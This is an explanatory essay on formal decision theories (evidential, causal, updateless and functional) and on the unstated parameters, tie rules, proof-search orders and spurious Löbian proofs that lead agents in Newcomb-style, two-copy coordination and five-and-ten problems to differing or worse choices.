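# Unstated Parameters in Formal Decision Theories: How They Were Found, and Whether Code or Machine-Checked Proofs Would Help

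## What does a decision theory have to specify?

Decision theory studies how an agent that cares about outcomes should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring about. Much of the field consists of proposed decision procedures, which are rules that take a description of a situation and return an action. Philosophers and economists wrote most of these rules for human readers, who fill small gaps without noticing them. Since 2009, a small research community has proposed procedures meant for computer programs, and several turned out to depend on choices their authors had not stated.

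Much of that work starts from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already made her forecast and left. She put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box.

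Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by what the act is evidence for. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by what the act would cause. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and the agent's choice can't change that. If p is the probability that the million is there, one-boxing has an expected value of p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so CDT recommends two-boxing.

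Philosophers still disagree about whether CDT or EDT is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the main objection to CDT, that one-boxers end up richer, and the usual reply, that the problem rewards irrationality. EDT has trouble with the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer.

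Two newer theories aim to do well in both cases. Wei Dai described updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A UDT agent considers what would follow if its code returned a given output, in every world it cares about, including those its observations seem to rule out. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent considers what would follow if its decision function returned a given output. A good predictor has in effect computed that same function, so her forecast depends on the output, and the FDT agent takes one box. The FDT agent smokes because the function's output has no effect on whether it has the lesion.

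### Why anyone wanted a theory precise enough to program

Most of this happened outside philosophy journals. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* traces Dai's early ideas to messages from 1999 and 2006 on the everything-list mailing list. Yudkowsky started the discussion forum LessWrong in February 2009, and Dai posted his theory there that August. Some of the technical argument then moved to a private mailing list, decision-theory-workshop. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley, California non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, opened its own forum for such research.

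In his post, Dai puts the reader in the position of an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code S and an input X, and asks what it should output. "Run S" doesn't answer this, because the question is what S should be. MIRI took up the subject out of worry about very capable systems. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about such a system, because it may meet situations its programmers never imagined. They want a theoretical account of why an algorithm should decide well, and they suspect that anyone who cannot formally state what the best decision is, even in theory, is not ready to build heuristics that approximate it.

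A decision theory is "precise enough to program" if it leaves nothing to the reader's judgment, even if it is impractical to run. One of the procedures that Soares and Fallenstein give would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program ever stops. They offer the procedure as a definition of choosing well.

### What the program needs

The obvious decision procedure is to calculate the expected utility of each available action and choose the action with the highest. Anyone who implements this in code has to supply at least five things.

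A decision theory has to specify, among other things, how a problem is represented. Newcomb's problem is told as a story, which has to be translated into a formal representation before a formula can be applied. EDT needs a probability distribution over acts, observations and outcomes. CDT also needs a graph of what causes what. Dai's version needs a list of programs that call the agent's code as a subroutine. The translation can determine the answer. The usual causal graph for Newcomb's problem has no arrow from the act to the contents of the opaque box, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. A modeller who thinks of the predictor as seeing the future might add that arrow, and the same formula would then recommend taking only the opaque box.

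The program also needs a set of options. Soares and Fallenstein take this set as given and acknowledge that identifying it may be hard when the boundary between agent and environment is unclear. Even in Newcomb's problem, someone has to decide whether the agent may toss a coin and how the predictor treats agents who do. The program must also specify whether the options are single actions or policies, where a policy assigns an output to every possible input.

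Most of the disagreement between the theories concerns how to evaluate "if I did this".

| Theory | What the modeller supplies | How the theory evaluates an option |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Beliefs, observation | Condition the beliefs on the observation and on the act |
| CDT | Beliefs, causal graph, observation | Condition on the observation, set the act by hand, update only what lies causally downstream |
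| UDT (2009) | Input, list of programs, utilities over how those programs run | Estimate how the programs would run if the agent's code returned this output on this input |
| FDT | Beliefs, graph of causal and logical dependence, observation | Set the output of the decision function by hand, update whatever depends on it |

Every row is harder to specify when the agent is a deterministic program, because the program returns exactly one output and provably does not return any of the others. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the agent knows that it will take the $10, then "I take the $5" has probability zero, and conditioning on it means dividing by zero. FDT has another form of the problem because it requires evaluating a counterpossible, the supposition that a fixed function returns an output it does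 not return.

Small conventions adopted to avoid such problems can change which act a theory recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares have EDT ignore any act that has probability zero. As they note, an EDT agent who starts out certain that she will take both boxes therefore takes both.

Starting beliefs are a separate item because the EDT formula takes a probability distribution as an input and doesn't specify where it comes from. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a consistent distribution may be difficult to build when the agent has beliefs about its own actions, because it must then assign probabilities to what the formula will output.

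Finally, a decision theory has to specify how to break ties. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 50.05% of the time, both choices have an expected value of $500,500 for an EDT agent, so "take the act with the highest expected utility" doesn't pick one, but a program still has to return one. Soares and Fallenstein address a related difficulty. Their procedure looks for proofs that a policy leads to a good outcome, and if it finds none, it returns the first policy in dictionary order.

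### Undeclared parameters

An undeclared parameter is a choice that anyone writing a working version of a procedure must make, that affects what the procedure recommends, and that the proposal does not mention. In a test for one, two competent programmers independently implement the same text without contradicting anything in it, then run their agents on the same problem. If the agents act differently, the programmers must have made different choices about something the text left open.

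By this test, the tie rule in EDT counts as an unstated parameter, but a minor one, because the agents choose differently only when the theory rates both acts equally. Cases where one agent gets a lower payoff than the other are the ones worth studying. The test also requires a loose reading of "the text", because a proposal usually contains both an idea in prose and a formula meant to capture it. The formula can fix a choice that its author didn't notice making. A second programmer, working from the prose, may then choose differently and be just as faithful to the idea.

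A declared placeholder, like an undeclared parameter, leads two programmers to build different agents, so we can distinguish the two only by what the author wrote. Dai's agent has to estimate how distant programs would run if its own code returned one output or another, which is a mathematical question it usually cannot settle by calculation. Dai says that handling this kind of uncertainty is an open problem, and he assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow produces the probabilities. He also calls the rule of maximising expected utility under such uncertainty a temporary placeholder. Yudkowsky and Soares are equally frank about FDT's graph, which nobody yet knows how to construct in general. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory. A critic can fairly call a theory with such a large gap unfinished, and Soares and Fallenstein call both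 CDT and UDT underspecified, but readers of these proposals can at least see what is missing.

A proof about an agent can be wrong even when the agent is fully specified. Suppose an author describes an agent completely but gives a flawed proof that it always cooperates with copies of itself. The two programmers would build agents that behave identically, but both agents would do something the author did not expect. The author must correct the theorem but can leave the procedure unchanged.

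Many published objections to decision theories are to verdicts the critic dislikes. In a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, FDT recommends taking only one box and leaving a visible $1,000 in the other. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that the rational choice there is to take both boxes, even though people who do so mostly end up poorer. He may be right, but his objection depends on FDT giving a definite answer in that case. A critic who points out an undeclared parameter is objecting that the theory doesn't give a definite answer.

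### Programs that search for proofs about themselves

Several of the new procedures act on proofs instead of probabilities, and their gaps are hard to see without a little logic.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms and inference rules for the whole numbers. A proof in PA is a finite list of steps that a machine can check. Kurt Gödel showed how to encode statements and proofs as numbers, so that PA can express claims about its own proofs. "PA has a proof of S" is usually written □S. Computer programs can be encoded in the same way, so PA can also express claims such as "program A returns 1".

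A formal system is sound if everything it proves is true. Mathematicians generally believe that Peano arithmetic (PA) is sound, but Gödel constructed true sentences that PA cannot prove. PA also cannot prove its own soundness. By Löb's theorem of 1955, PA can prove "if S is provable in PA, then S" only when it already proves S (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Provability Logic*). *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (Yudkowsky, 2020) uses the example "1 + 2 = 5". If PA proved "if PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5", it would also prove that 1 + 2 = 5.

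The proof of the theorem relies on a self-referential sentence L, built so that L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S".

1. Suppose L has a proof. Then PA proves "if L is provable, then S". PA can also confirm that L has a proof, because it can check the proof. Putting these together, PA proves S. So □L implies □S, and PA can carry out this reasoning itself.
2. By assumption, PA proves that □S implies S. So PA proves that □L implies S.
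3. But "□L implies S" is what L says. PA has therefore proved L.
4. Since L has a proof, PA proves □L, and with step 2 it proves S.

MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a primer by the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire, explains that a theorem about arithmetic kept appearing in papers about agents because it illustrates the self-reference involved when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. Vladimir Slepnev, posting on LessWrong as Cousin it, gave a small example in *AI cooperation in practice*. Program A knows its own source code and checks every possible proof up to some enormous length. It returns 1 if it finds a proof that A returns 1, and returns 0 otherwise.

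At first sight either answer seems consistent. If there is a proof, A finds it and returns 1, and if there is none, A returns 0. Löb's theorem breaks the symmetry. Anyone who reads the source code can see that if a proof of "A returns 1" exists, then A returns 1, and PA can establish this too. That is the condition of the theorem, with "A returns 1" as S. So PA proves that A returns 1, and A, given a long enough search, finds a proof and returns 1. (The length limit takes some care, but versions of the theorem for proofs of bounded length exist.)

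*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applies the same argument to a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots therefore cooperate, and if PA is sound, no opponent can trick a FairBot into cooperating while betraying it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the derivation almost line for line. The same mechanism can also give an agent a spurious proof, which is a valid proof of "if I do a, the payoff is u" where the statement is true only because the agent does not do a.

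Slepnev also worked through a longer program. It searches first for a proof that it returns 1, then for a proof that it returns 2, then 3. It returns the first number for which it finds a proof, or 0 if all three searches fail. This program returns 1, provided the proof checker proves only true statements. By the same argument, a program that looked for 2 first would return 2. Slepnev's description specifies the order, so two programmers working from it would get the same result. If he had written only that the program looks for a proof of what it returns and then returns that, one programmer could have built a program that returns 1 and the other a program that returns 2.

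## Does updateless decision theory choose an action or a whole policy?

Dai's original theory, UDT1, picks an action for the input the agent has just received. His revision, UDT1.1, first picks a complete policy and then takes the action that policy assigns to the input. When Dai published UDT1 in August 2009, he assumed the two methods were equivalent. About six months later he found a problem where they give different results.

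### The 2009 procedure

*Towards a New Decision Theory* represents each world a UDT1 agent cares about as a program that may call the agent's code, S, as a subroutine. The agent comes with a list of these programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on. Running a program produces an execution history, the full record of what happens in that world. The agent's utility function assigns a number to every combination of histories, one per program. If the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on events in the others, it can use a simpler setup, with a probability for each program and a utility function for each program's history.

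The input X contains all the agent's memories and everything it currently perceives. Given X, the agent works through four steps.

1. Take a possible output Y, and suppose that S returns Y on input X.
2. Ask the mathematical intuition module how the programs would run in that case. The module returns a probability for every combination of histories.
3. Multiply each probability by the utility of that combination, and add up the products.
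4. Do the same for every other output, then return the output with the highest total.

Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, put this into compact notation. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the histories will be E if the agent returns Y on input X, and U(E) is the utility of those histories. The agent returns the Y that maximises

EU(X, Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), summed over all E.

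Most of the difficulty is in step 2. If a world program calls S on X, it receives Y, and the agent can trace the effects from there. But a program might instead contain different code that gives the same answers as S on all inputs, or only on some. The choice of Y then also determines what that code returns, an effect Dai calls a logical consequence. Copies of the agent that receive inputs other than X are harder to handle. Supposing that S returns Y on X doesn't determine what S returns on other inputs, so the module has to guess.

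Neither of the examples Dai wrote as code tests that guess. One is counterfactual mugging, a problem devised by Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. If a coin lands heads, a predictor asks the agent for the $100. If the coin lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays ends up with $0 or $10,100, for an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 either way. UDT1 therefore pays, as long as the module links the prediction closely enough to the agent's output. The payoff depends on what S returns for a single input, "heads", so the best action and the best policy are the same.

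The other example has an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent gives a probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores the prediction. S runs ten times, each time on a different input, the record of earlier draws. The scores are added together and no prediction affects another's score, so making the best prediction for each input also gives the best policy. Dai suggests that S could approximate the answer by generating random functions from histories to predictions and looking for one that scores well. The four steps don't describe this kind of search over policies.

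Readers could easily think the post has the agent choose either an action or a whole policy. A commenter on the post wondered how the updateless algorithm related to one that looks up X in a giant table of the best output for every input the agent might meet. In 2024 a reader still had the impression from Dai's early posts that UDT, by definition, computes the best policy in advance. Dai replied by quoting his explanation of why he had revised UDT.

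### Two copies and two letters

Dai gave that account in February 2010. He wrote that, when explaining how UDT1 solved a problem, he had often described the agent as finding the best function from inputs to outputs and then returning that function's value for its input. Under his actual definition, the agent looked only for the best output for one input. He had assumed that this would somehow produce the best function, because the module accounts for logical links between different runs of the same code. He called this a bug and thought that timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, probably had it too, though he didn't feel he understood that theory well enough to be sure.

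In his counterexample, someone copies an agent and tells one copy that its number is 1 and the other that its number is 2. Each copy answers A or B without talking to the other. If the answers differ, each copy gets $10, and if they match, neither gets anything. Both copies care about the total, so the best result is worth $20.

Copy 1 has to work out what S returns on input 2 if S returns A on input 1. If the module's answer is A, then by symmetry copy 2 would choose B if copy 1 chose B, so both options are worth nothing. If the module's answer is B, then by symmetry copy 2 would choose A if copy 1 chose B, so both options are worth 20 and copy 1 might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

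The table gives the values under four possible modules, with ties broken alphabetically. Dai considered the first two, and McAllister wrote out the last one a few months later.

| What the module predicts | Copy 1: value of A, B | Copy 2: value of A, B | Answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other copy gives the same letter | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | A, A | $0 |
| The other copy gives the opposite letter | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | A, A | $0 |
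| The other copy gives either letter with even chances | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | A, A | $0 |
| Copy 1 gives A and copy 2 gives B | 20, 0 | 0, 20 | A, B | $20 |

Only the last module avoids a tie. In the other three rows, whether the copies get $20 or nothing depends on how they break ties. If copy 1 breaks ties in favour of A and copy 2 in favour of B, they get $20 in every row. If each copy tosses its own coin, they average $10. Dai had said that the module was missing, but he had given no rule for breaking ties.

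Several commenters thought the game was easy. Mitchell Porter explained that, as copy 1, he would choose A because the pairing A = 1, B = 2 had occurred to him unprompted and would probably occur to his copy. Another commenter rejected the symmetry argument because "1" and "2" are different inputs. Dai answered that he wanted to know whether an algorithm could find the right answer using only the logical links between its own runs. He had never doubted that someone could find it. Porter's solution works because he already associated the letters of the alphabet, in order, with the counting numbers. A programmer who wants an agent to use the same solution has to write that association into the code.

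### Choosing the policy first

UDT1.1 begins by setting the input aside. The agent lists every policy it could follow, works out how the world programs would run under each one, and picks the best. Only then does it look at X, and it returns whatever the chosen policy assigns to X. In McAllister's notation, the module now takes a policy f in place of an input and an output. The agent finds the policy f* that maximises

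EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over all E,

and returns f*(X).

The two-copy game has four policies. The two that give the same letter on both inputs are worth $0, while "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" are each worth $20. A policy already specifies what both copies answer, so neither copy has to guess about the other, and the module has almost nothing to do. The two $20 policies tie, but this is harmless if both copies break the tie in the same way. Dai has the agent pick the first, so copy 1 answers A, copy 2 answers B, and they collect $20.

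Neither Dai nor McAllister states a general tie rule for UDT1.1, and a careless one can bring the problem back. Suppose the rule is that, among equally good policies, the agent prefers the one that gives A on its own input. Copy 1 then picks "A on 1, B on 2", copy 2 picks "B on 1, A on 2", and both answer A. The tie rule must therefore ignore the input. McAllister comes close to requiring this, since his agent finds f* in a calculation that doesn't depend on any input, but a reader has to notice that the calculation includes breaking ties.

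The fix also depends on the two agents sharing their code and preferences, as Dai said. In the comments, McAllister imagined that the labels were ♠ and ♣ and the players ran different programs. Neither would know how the other represents those symbols internally, or which one it puts first, so they would have no common list of policies to choose from. Another commenter replied that they couldn't coordinate unless they could communicate, such as by talking or reading each other's source code.

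There are also far more policies than actions. An agent that sees one of two signals in each of ten rounds, and responds each time with one of two actions, has 2,046 possible inputs, one for every sequence of signals it might have seen so far. It has 2 to the power 2,046 policies, a number with more than 600 digits. UDT1 would compare only two outputs each time the agent responds. This difference helps to explain why people kept looking for a way to decide locally. It isn't an objection to UDT1.1 as a definition of choosing well, because Dai offered his brute-force search only as a simple way of describing the theory.

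There was also some doubt about what a policy is. Nesov objected that a simple mapping from inputs to outputs can't represent an interactive strategy, in which each output affects the next input. But the input X contains the agent's whole memory, so a mapping with an entry for every possible past seems able to represent such a strategy. A later version, UDT 2, represents policies as programs anyway. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* explains that UDT 2 also lets the agent decide how long to think before it settles on a policy.

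### Was the module to blame?

In June 2010 McAllister linked to his formal write-up in a LessWrong post, and commenters argued about whether the revision had been necessary. Nesov thought it hadn't, and suggested that each copy could decide for itself and treat the other as part of its environment. Dai replied that UDT1 already worked this way, and asked how that approach would solve the two-copy game.

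Nesov answered that Dai was wrong to assume symmetry. S returns only one letter on input 1. If that letter is A, then "S returns B on input 1" is false, and a false statement implies anything, so what follows from B needn't mirror what follows from A. The agent probably can't prove which supposition is false, so it has to work with probabilities, and Nesov saw no reason for those to be symmetric either. Dai wasn't persuaded. He said that something in the algorithm would have to make the module treat the two cases differently, and he could find nothing in UDT1 that would.

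McAllister supported Nesov's position with a module, shown in the last row of the table (he corrected a slip in his first version). He thought its predictions were sensible as well as profitable. If copy 2 answers B and someone interferes with copy 1 to make it answer B too, then both copies answer B, as the module predicts.

Nesov called this cheating, although McAllister was trying to support him. He objected that anyone free to design the module can make the agent do anything, and could "prove" in the same way that some UDT1 agent makes the worst possible choice. McAllister replied that he was only giving an existence proof. Dai had never said where the module comes from, so an agent with this module counts as a UDT1 agent. Since that agent wins, McAllister argued, finding a winning agent doesn't require moving to UDT1.1.

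He then tried to reach a winning module without assuming the right answer. He proposed three conditions for a problem this simple:

- The module is certain which history follows from each output.
- The agent receives the utility it expects.
- If someone changed the agent's output on one input and left everything else alone, the resulting history would be the one the module predicts for that output.

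McAllister checked every case by hand and found that only two modules meet all three conditions. In one, copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B. In the other, copy 1 answers B and copy 2 answers A. Each module earns $20.

This is because, under these conditions, each copy's module correctly predicts the other copy's output and holds that prediction fixed whichever output the copy considers for itself. Each copy therefore chooses the best reply to the other's actual output. Such a pair of outputs is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither copy can gain by changing its own output alone. If the copies can't randomise, the two-copy game has only two equilibria, and both are worth 20.

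In other games, a module that meets all three conditions can do worse. Suppose the copies, still numbered 1 and 2, get $5 each if both answer A, $10 each if both answer B, and nothing if they differ. A module can meet the conditions while both copies answer A, since neither gains by switching on its own, and they then get $10 in total instead of $20. UDT1.1 compares the policies directly and has both copies answer B. McAllister didn't expect his conditions to work in general, and he suspected that in some game they would exclude every winning agent.

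Nesov objected instead that McAllister had given no reason to prefer either of the two surviving modules. He argued that if the builder can't tell which is right, the agent can't either, so a module's certainty would have to rest on a deduction that nobody knows how to make. McAllister thought that a builder could take the first module in alphabetical order. Nesov answered that a builder doesn't get to choose the module's output for a particular game, because the module is a general algorithm that examines world programs, and its probabilities are whatever it computes with the resources it has.

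He did allow that such an algorithm might lean slightly one way, perhaps by enough to settle the game. The result would depend on which way it leaned for each copy. Suppose the module gives a 51% chance that copy 1 answers A and a 51% chance that copy 2 answers B. For copy 1, A is then worth $10.20 and B is worth $9.80. For copy 2 the values are reversed, so they answer A and B and get $20. But if the module gives each copy a 51% chance of answering A, both answer B and get nothing.

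McAllister and Nesov eventually agreed that a full solution within UDT1 would be a formal theory under which a builder could build only winning agents. McAllister had a fair point that the 2009 formula doesn't imply that the agent loses, since Dai's argument also needs symmetry and a tie rule, which the formula doesn't contain. But a formula that permits every possible answer doesn't recommend one, and Nesov was right that choosing a module to fit the game doesn't change this. The missing module, which Dai had declared, also doesn't explain the whole problem. Two programmers could agree on a module that gives even chances to everything the agent's choice leaves open, and one could still build an agent that optimises its output and gets $0 while the other builds one that optimises its policy and gets $20.

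### Selecting an equilibrium or reaching one

After Yudkowsky and Soares published FDT, Slepnev and another contributor disagreed about what UDT1.1 had added. The other contributor thought that the best policy for a group of copies is also a Nash equilibrium among them, so an agent that chooses the best policy also selects the best equilibrium. Slepnev thought that UDT1.1 only makes more equilibria reachable, by correcting how UDT1 handles observations. He offered two games to distinguish the ideas.

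In his first game, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. If both press button 1, each wins $100. If both press button 2, each wins $200. If they press different buttons, they win nothing. The game has two equilibria, but UDT1 does well because both players run the same code on the same input, so supposing that S returns "2" means supposing that both press button 2.

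In Slepnev's second game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. If both players obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they win nothing. Obeying is better whatever the other player does, so the game has only one equilibrium and the players don't have to select among several. Slepnev nevertheless held that UDT1 can't solve this game and UDT1.1 can.

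He was thinking of versions of both theories that search for proofs. His UDT1 agent looks for a proof that if every instance of it with the same observation takes a certain action, the utility will be a certain amount. A player ordered to press button 1 can't easily prove such a statement, because the payoff also depends on another player, who may have different orders. The UDT1.1 agent can prove that the policy "press whichever button the experimenter names" yields $500.

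The other contributor had the mathematical intuition module in mind, and couldn't see why the second game was difficult unless the agent believed that its own obedience made the other player less likely to obey. Even with that belief, obeying is never worth less than disobeying. If q is the probability that the other player obeys when this one does, obeying is worth 500q + 100(1 − q), which is at least $100, while disobeying is worth at most $100. The two can tie only if the module assigns probability 1 to the other player doing the opposite. A UDT1 agent with almost any module therefore wins a game that Slepnev's UDT1 agent can't solve. Slepnev recognised that they had been discussing different versions, and said that nobody would know how the module-based ones compare until someone formalised the module.

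He also denied that UDT1.1 was essentially a way of breaking ties, which every decision theory has to do. He said that UDT1 would still fail in a variant of the two-copy game where both copies prefer the same one of the two winning outcomes. This is again clearest for agents that search for proofs. Suppose that "A on 1, B on 2" pays 22 in total and the reverse still pays 20. With the even-chance module, copy 1 values A at 11 and B at 10, while copy 2 values B at 11 and A at 10, so they coordinate and collect 22. The module that predicts opposite letters also succeeds. The module that predicts matching letters still makes every option worth 0, so the copies still get nothing if they break ties alphabetically. UDT1's trouble in Dai's game is therefore due partly to ties and partly to the guess about the other copy.

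Neither side thought that UDT1.1 had solved coordination between agents who want different things. In 2010, Dai had described a game in which two otherwise identical agents get nothing if they make the same choice. If they choose differently, one gets 5 and the other gets 4, depending on who chose which option. He saw no principled way for them to decide who gets the 5. Nesov observed that an agent deciding before it receives its number can control both of its later copies, but that two agents with nothing in common don't share an earlier self that could do this.

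*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* develops the same worry using the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. UDT1.1 ensures that an agent "can hunt stag with itself", because its copies start from the same beliefs and so compute the same policy. But two different updateless agents each commit to a policy without looking at what the other has done. The essay suggests that they would have to learn about each other, either by playing repeatedly or by imagining repeated play. However, repeating a game usually adds equilibria, and some of the new ones can be very bad for everyone.

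## How can a valid proof lead an agent to the worse action?

Both of Dai's theories need a mathematical intuition module that nobody knew how to build. In 2010 Slepnev replaced it with a search for formal proofs, which any programmer could write. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, he treats the world as a program that calls the agent and returns a payoff. The agent is also a program, which returns an action and can read the source code of both. Nothing is random or hidden, so the agent's code already determines what it will do.

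The agent checks every proof up to some maximum length and records each theorem of the form "if I do a, the payoff is u". When the search ends, it takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can prove from the world's code that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so it takes one box.

In PA, a false statement implies anything, so if the agent takes one box, the statement "if I take both boxes, the payoff is a trillion dollars" is true. A proof of that statement would ruin the agent's comparison, but Slepnev argues that the agent can't find one if PA is sound. If it did, a trillion would be the highest payoff it had proved, so it would take both boxes and receive $1,000, and PA would have proved something false. When the agent acts on a theorem, it makes the "if" part true, so it receives the highest payoff it has proved.

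One reader of this argument wondered why the agent couldn't follow it too. If it could, the agent would know that it won't take both boxes, and could then prove anything about what happens if it takes them. The reader soon saw that the agent can't follow the argument, because the argument assumes that PA is consistent and PA can't prove that.

The 2010 agent does well as long as its limit on proof length allows the ordinary proofs, which trace what the world program does with each action. If the limit is long enough for the ordinary proof about the worse action but too short for the one about the better action, the agent may find only the worse action's payoff and choose that action. Slepnev later called the limit a "magic constant" because nothing in the world's code determines it. Without it, the agent would need another rule for when to stop searching. A natural rule is to stop once it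 has one theorem for each action. The agent would then act on the first payoff it proves for each action, which may not be the one an ordinary proof would give.

### The five-and-ten problem

The standard example is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, where the payoff is the value of the bill. The agent goes through proofs in some order, keeps the first payoff it proves for each bill, and takes the bill with the higher one. *UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, MIRI, October 2014) derives the failure, in which the agent takes the $5 bill, in nine lines that Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove. Two of those lines, marked with asterisks, require the agent to know something about its own search order.

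1. If the agent takes the $5, the payoff is 5. This follows from the world's code.
2. PA has a proof of line 1.
3. (∗) The agent finds that proof and records 5 for the $5 bill.
4. Suppose PA has a proof that the agent takes the $5.
5. Then PA has a proof that the agent doesn't take the $10, because it takes only one bill.
6. Then PA has a proof that if the agent takes the $10, the payoff is 0, because anything follows from a false supposition.
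7. (∗) Then the agent finds the proof in line 6 before it finds a proof of any other payoff for the $10 bill, and records 0.
8. Then the agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. So if PA has a proof that the agent takes the $5, the agent does take it.
9. By Löb's theorem, the agent takes the $5.

If PA is sound, the agent actually takes the $5. Every step is valid, but the proof in line 6 is spurious because it doesn't depend on what the world program would pay an agent that took the $10.

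Both marked lines move from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds this proof first". Line 7 is more demanding because, on the supposition in line 4, PA can prove that the $10 bill pays 0, that it pays 10, and that it pays a million. PA therefore also has to prove that the search reaches 0 before the others. Not every agent can satisfy both lines. If every agent could, the same argument with the bills swapped would prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

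The agent in *Embedded Agency* makes the same mistake. It looks for a proof of a pair of statements, "if I take the $5, the payoff is x" and "if I take the $10, the payoff is y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. If the search runs out, it takes the $10. An agent that searches for long enough takes the $5, even though the $10 is worth more. Consider the pair with x = 5 and y = 0. If PA has a proof of it, the agent takes the $5, which makes both statements true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves the pair. The search order doesn't matter here because any proof with x greater than y leads to the same action.

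Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the $10 bill the default. If the $5 bill were the default instead, the agent would take the $10 if it found a proof with y greater than x, and the $5 otherwise. The ordinary proof has x = 5 and y = 10, so this agent takes the $10. Two programmers writing an agent that looks for a proof that one bill is better could easily choose different defaults, and one of their agents would get $5 less.

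An agent could avoid reasoning about its own code by calculating what the world program would return if some other program, one that always takes the $10, stood in its place. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this gives the right payoffs whenever the payoff depends only on the action, but he rejects it because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may run a rewritten version of the agent's code. An agent that varies only its own action, while holding the rewritten version's output fixed, will treat the prediction as fixed too and take both boxes. To find the connection between its action and the prediction, the agent has to prove things about its own program.

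### A proof searcher built to mislead

According to Slepnev, Benja Fallenstein first noticed that spurious proofs were a problem for UDT. Nesov and another LessWrong contributor, orthonormal, asked for a precise example, and in March 2012 Slepnev gave them one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. In this example, a separate program, Q, gives the agent a proof, and the agent checks it instead of searching for proofs itself.

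The world pays 5 if the agent takes action 1 and 10 if it does anything else. The agent accepts a proof if it is valid and shows that some action a pays u and that not taking a pays at most u. It then takes a. If the proof fails the check, the agent decides in some other way. Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds one of the following statement, X, and passes it on:

"If the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 5, and if it doesn't, the payoff is at most 5."

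X has a proof, even though its second half looks false because the alternative pays 10. To see why, first suppose that X has a proof. Q will find it, and the agent will check it and take action 1. The payoff is then 5, so the first half is true. The second half is also true, because it is about a case that doesn't arise. So if X has a proof, X is true. PA can prove this implication from the source code, so by Löb's theorem X does have a proof. Q therefore finds one, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5.

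Slepnev needed Q because his first idea, an agent that receives a fixed proof as its input, doesn't work. The proof would have to contain a statement about how the agent responds to that same proof, and no proof is long enough to contain itself. X avoids this problem by referring to the short program that generates the proof.

Nesov pointed out that two features are dangerous in combination: Q ignores ordinary proofs and keeps searching for the spurious one, and the agent acts on any valid proof it receives. Slepnev concluded that valid arguments can make such an agent choose any action. The module missing from UDT1 must therefore do more than return only valid mathematics. Dai had said the module was missing, but he hadn't listed this requirement.

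A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post had already found a probabilistic version of the problem. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. A module assigns 99% probability to "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and 99% to "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5". The agent takes action 2, and both statements are true, the first because the agent never takes action 1. The commenter had once hoped to judge modules by how much probability they gave to false statements. This module would pass that test, even though the agent using it gets 995 less than it could have.

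Nobody would build Q by accident, but Slepnev warned that an ordinary design could have the same effect. Suppose the world program does a long calculation before it pays 10. The ordinary proof that the other action is better has to work through that calculation, so it gets longer. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about the same length, because it doesn't depend on what happens in that branch. A programmer might reasonably have the agent look first at actions that are likely to have short proofs, and the agent might then find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent may take the right action because of a spurious proof, and a test that checked only its choice would miss the fault.

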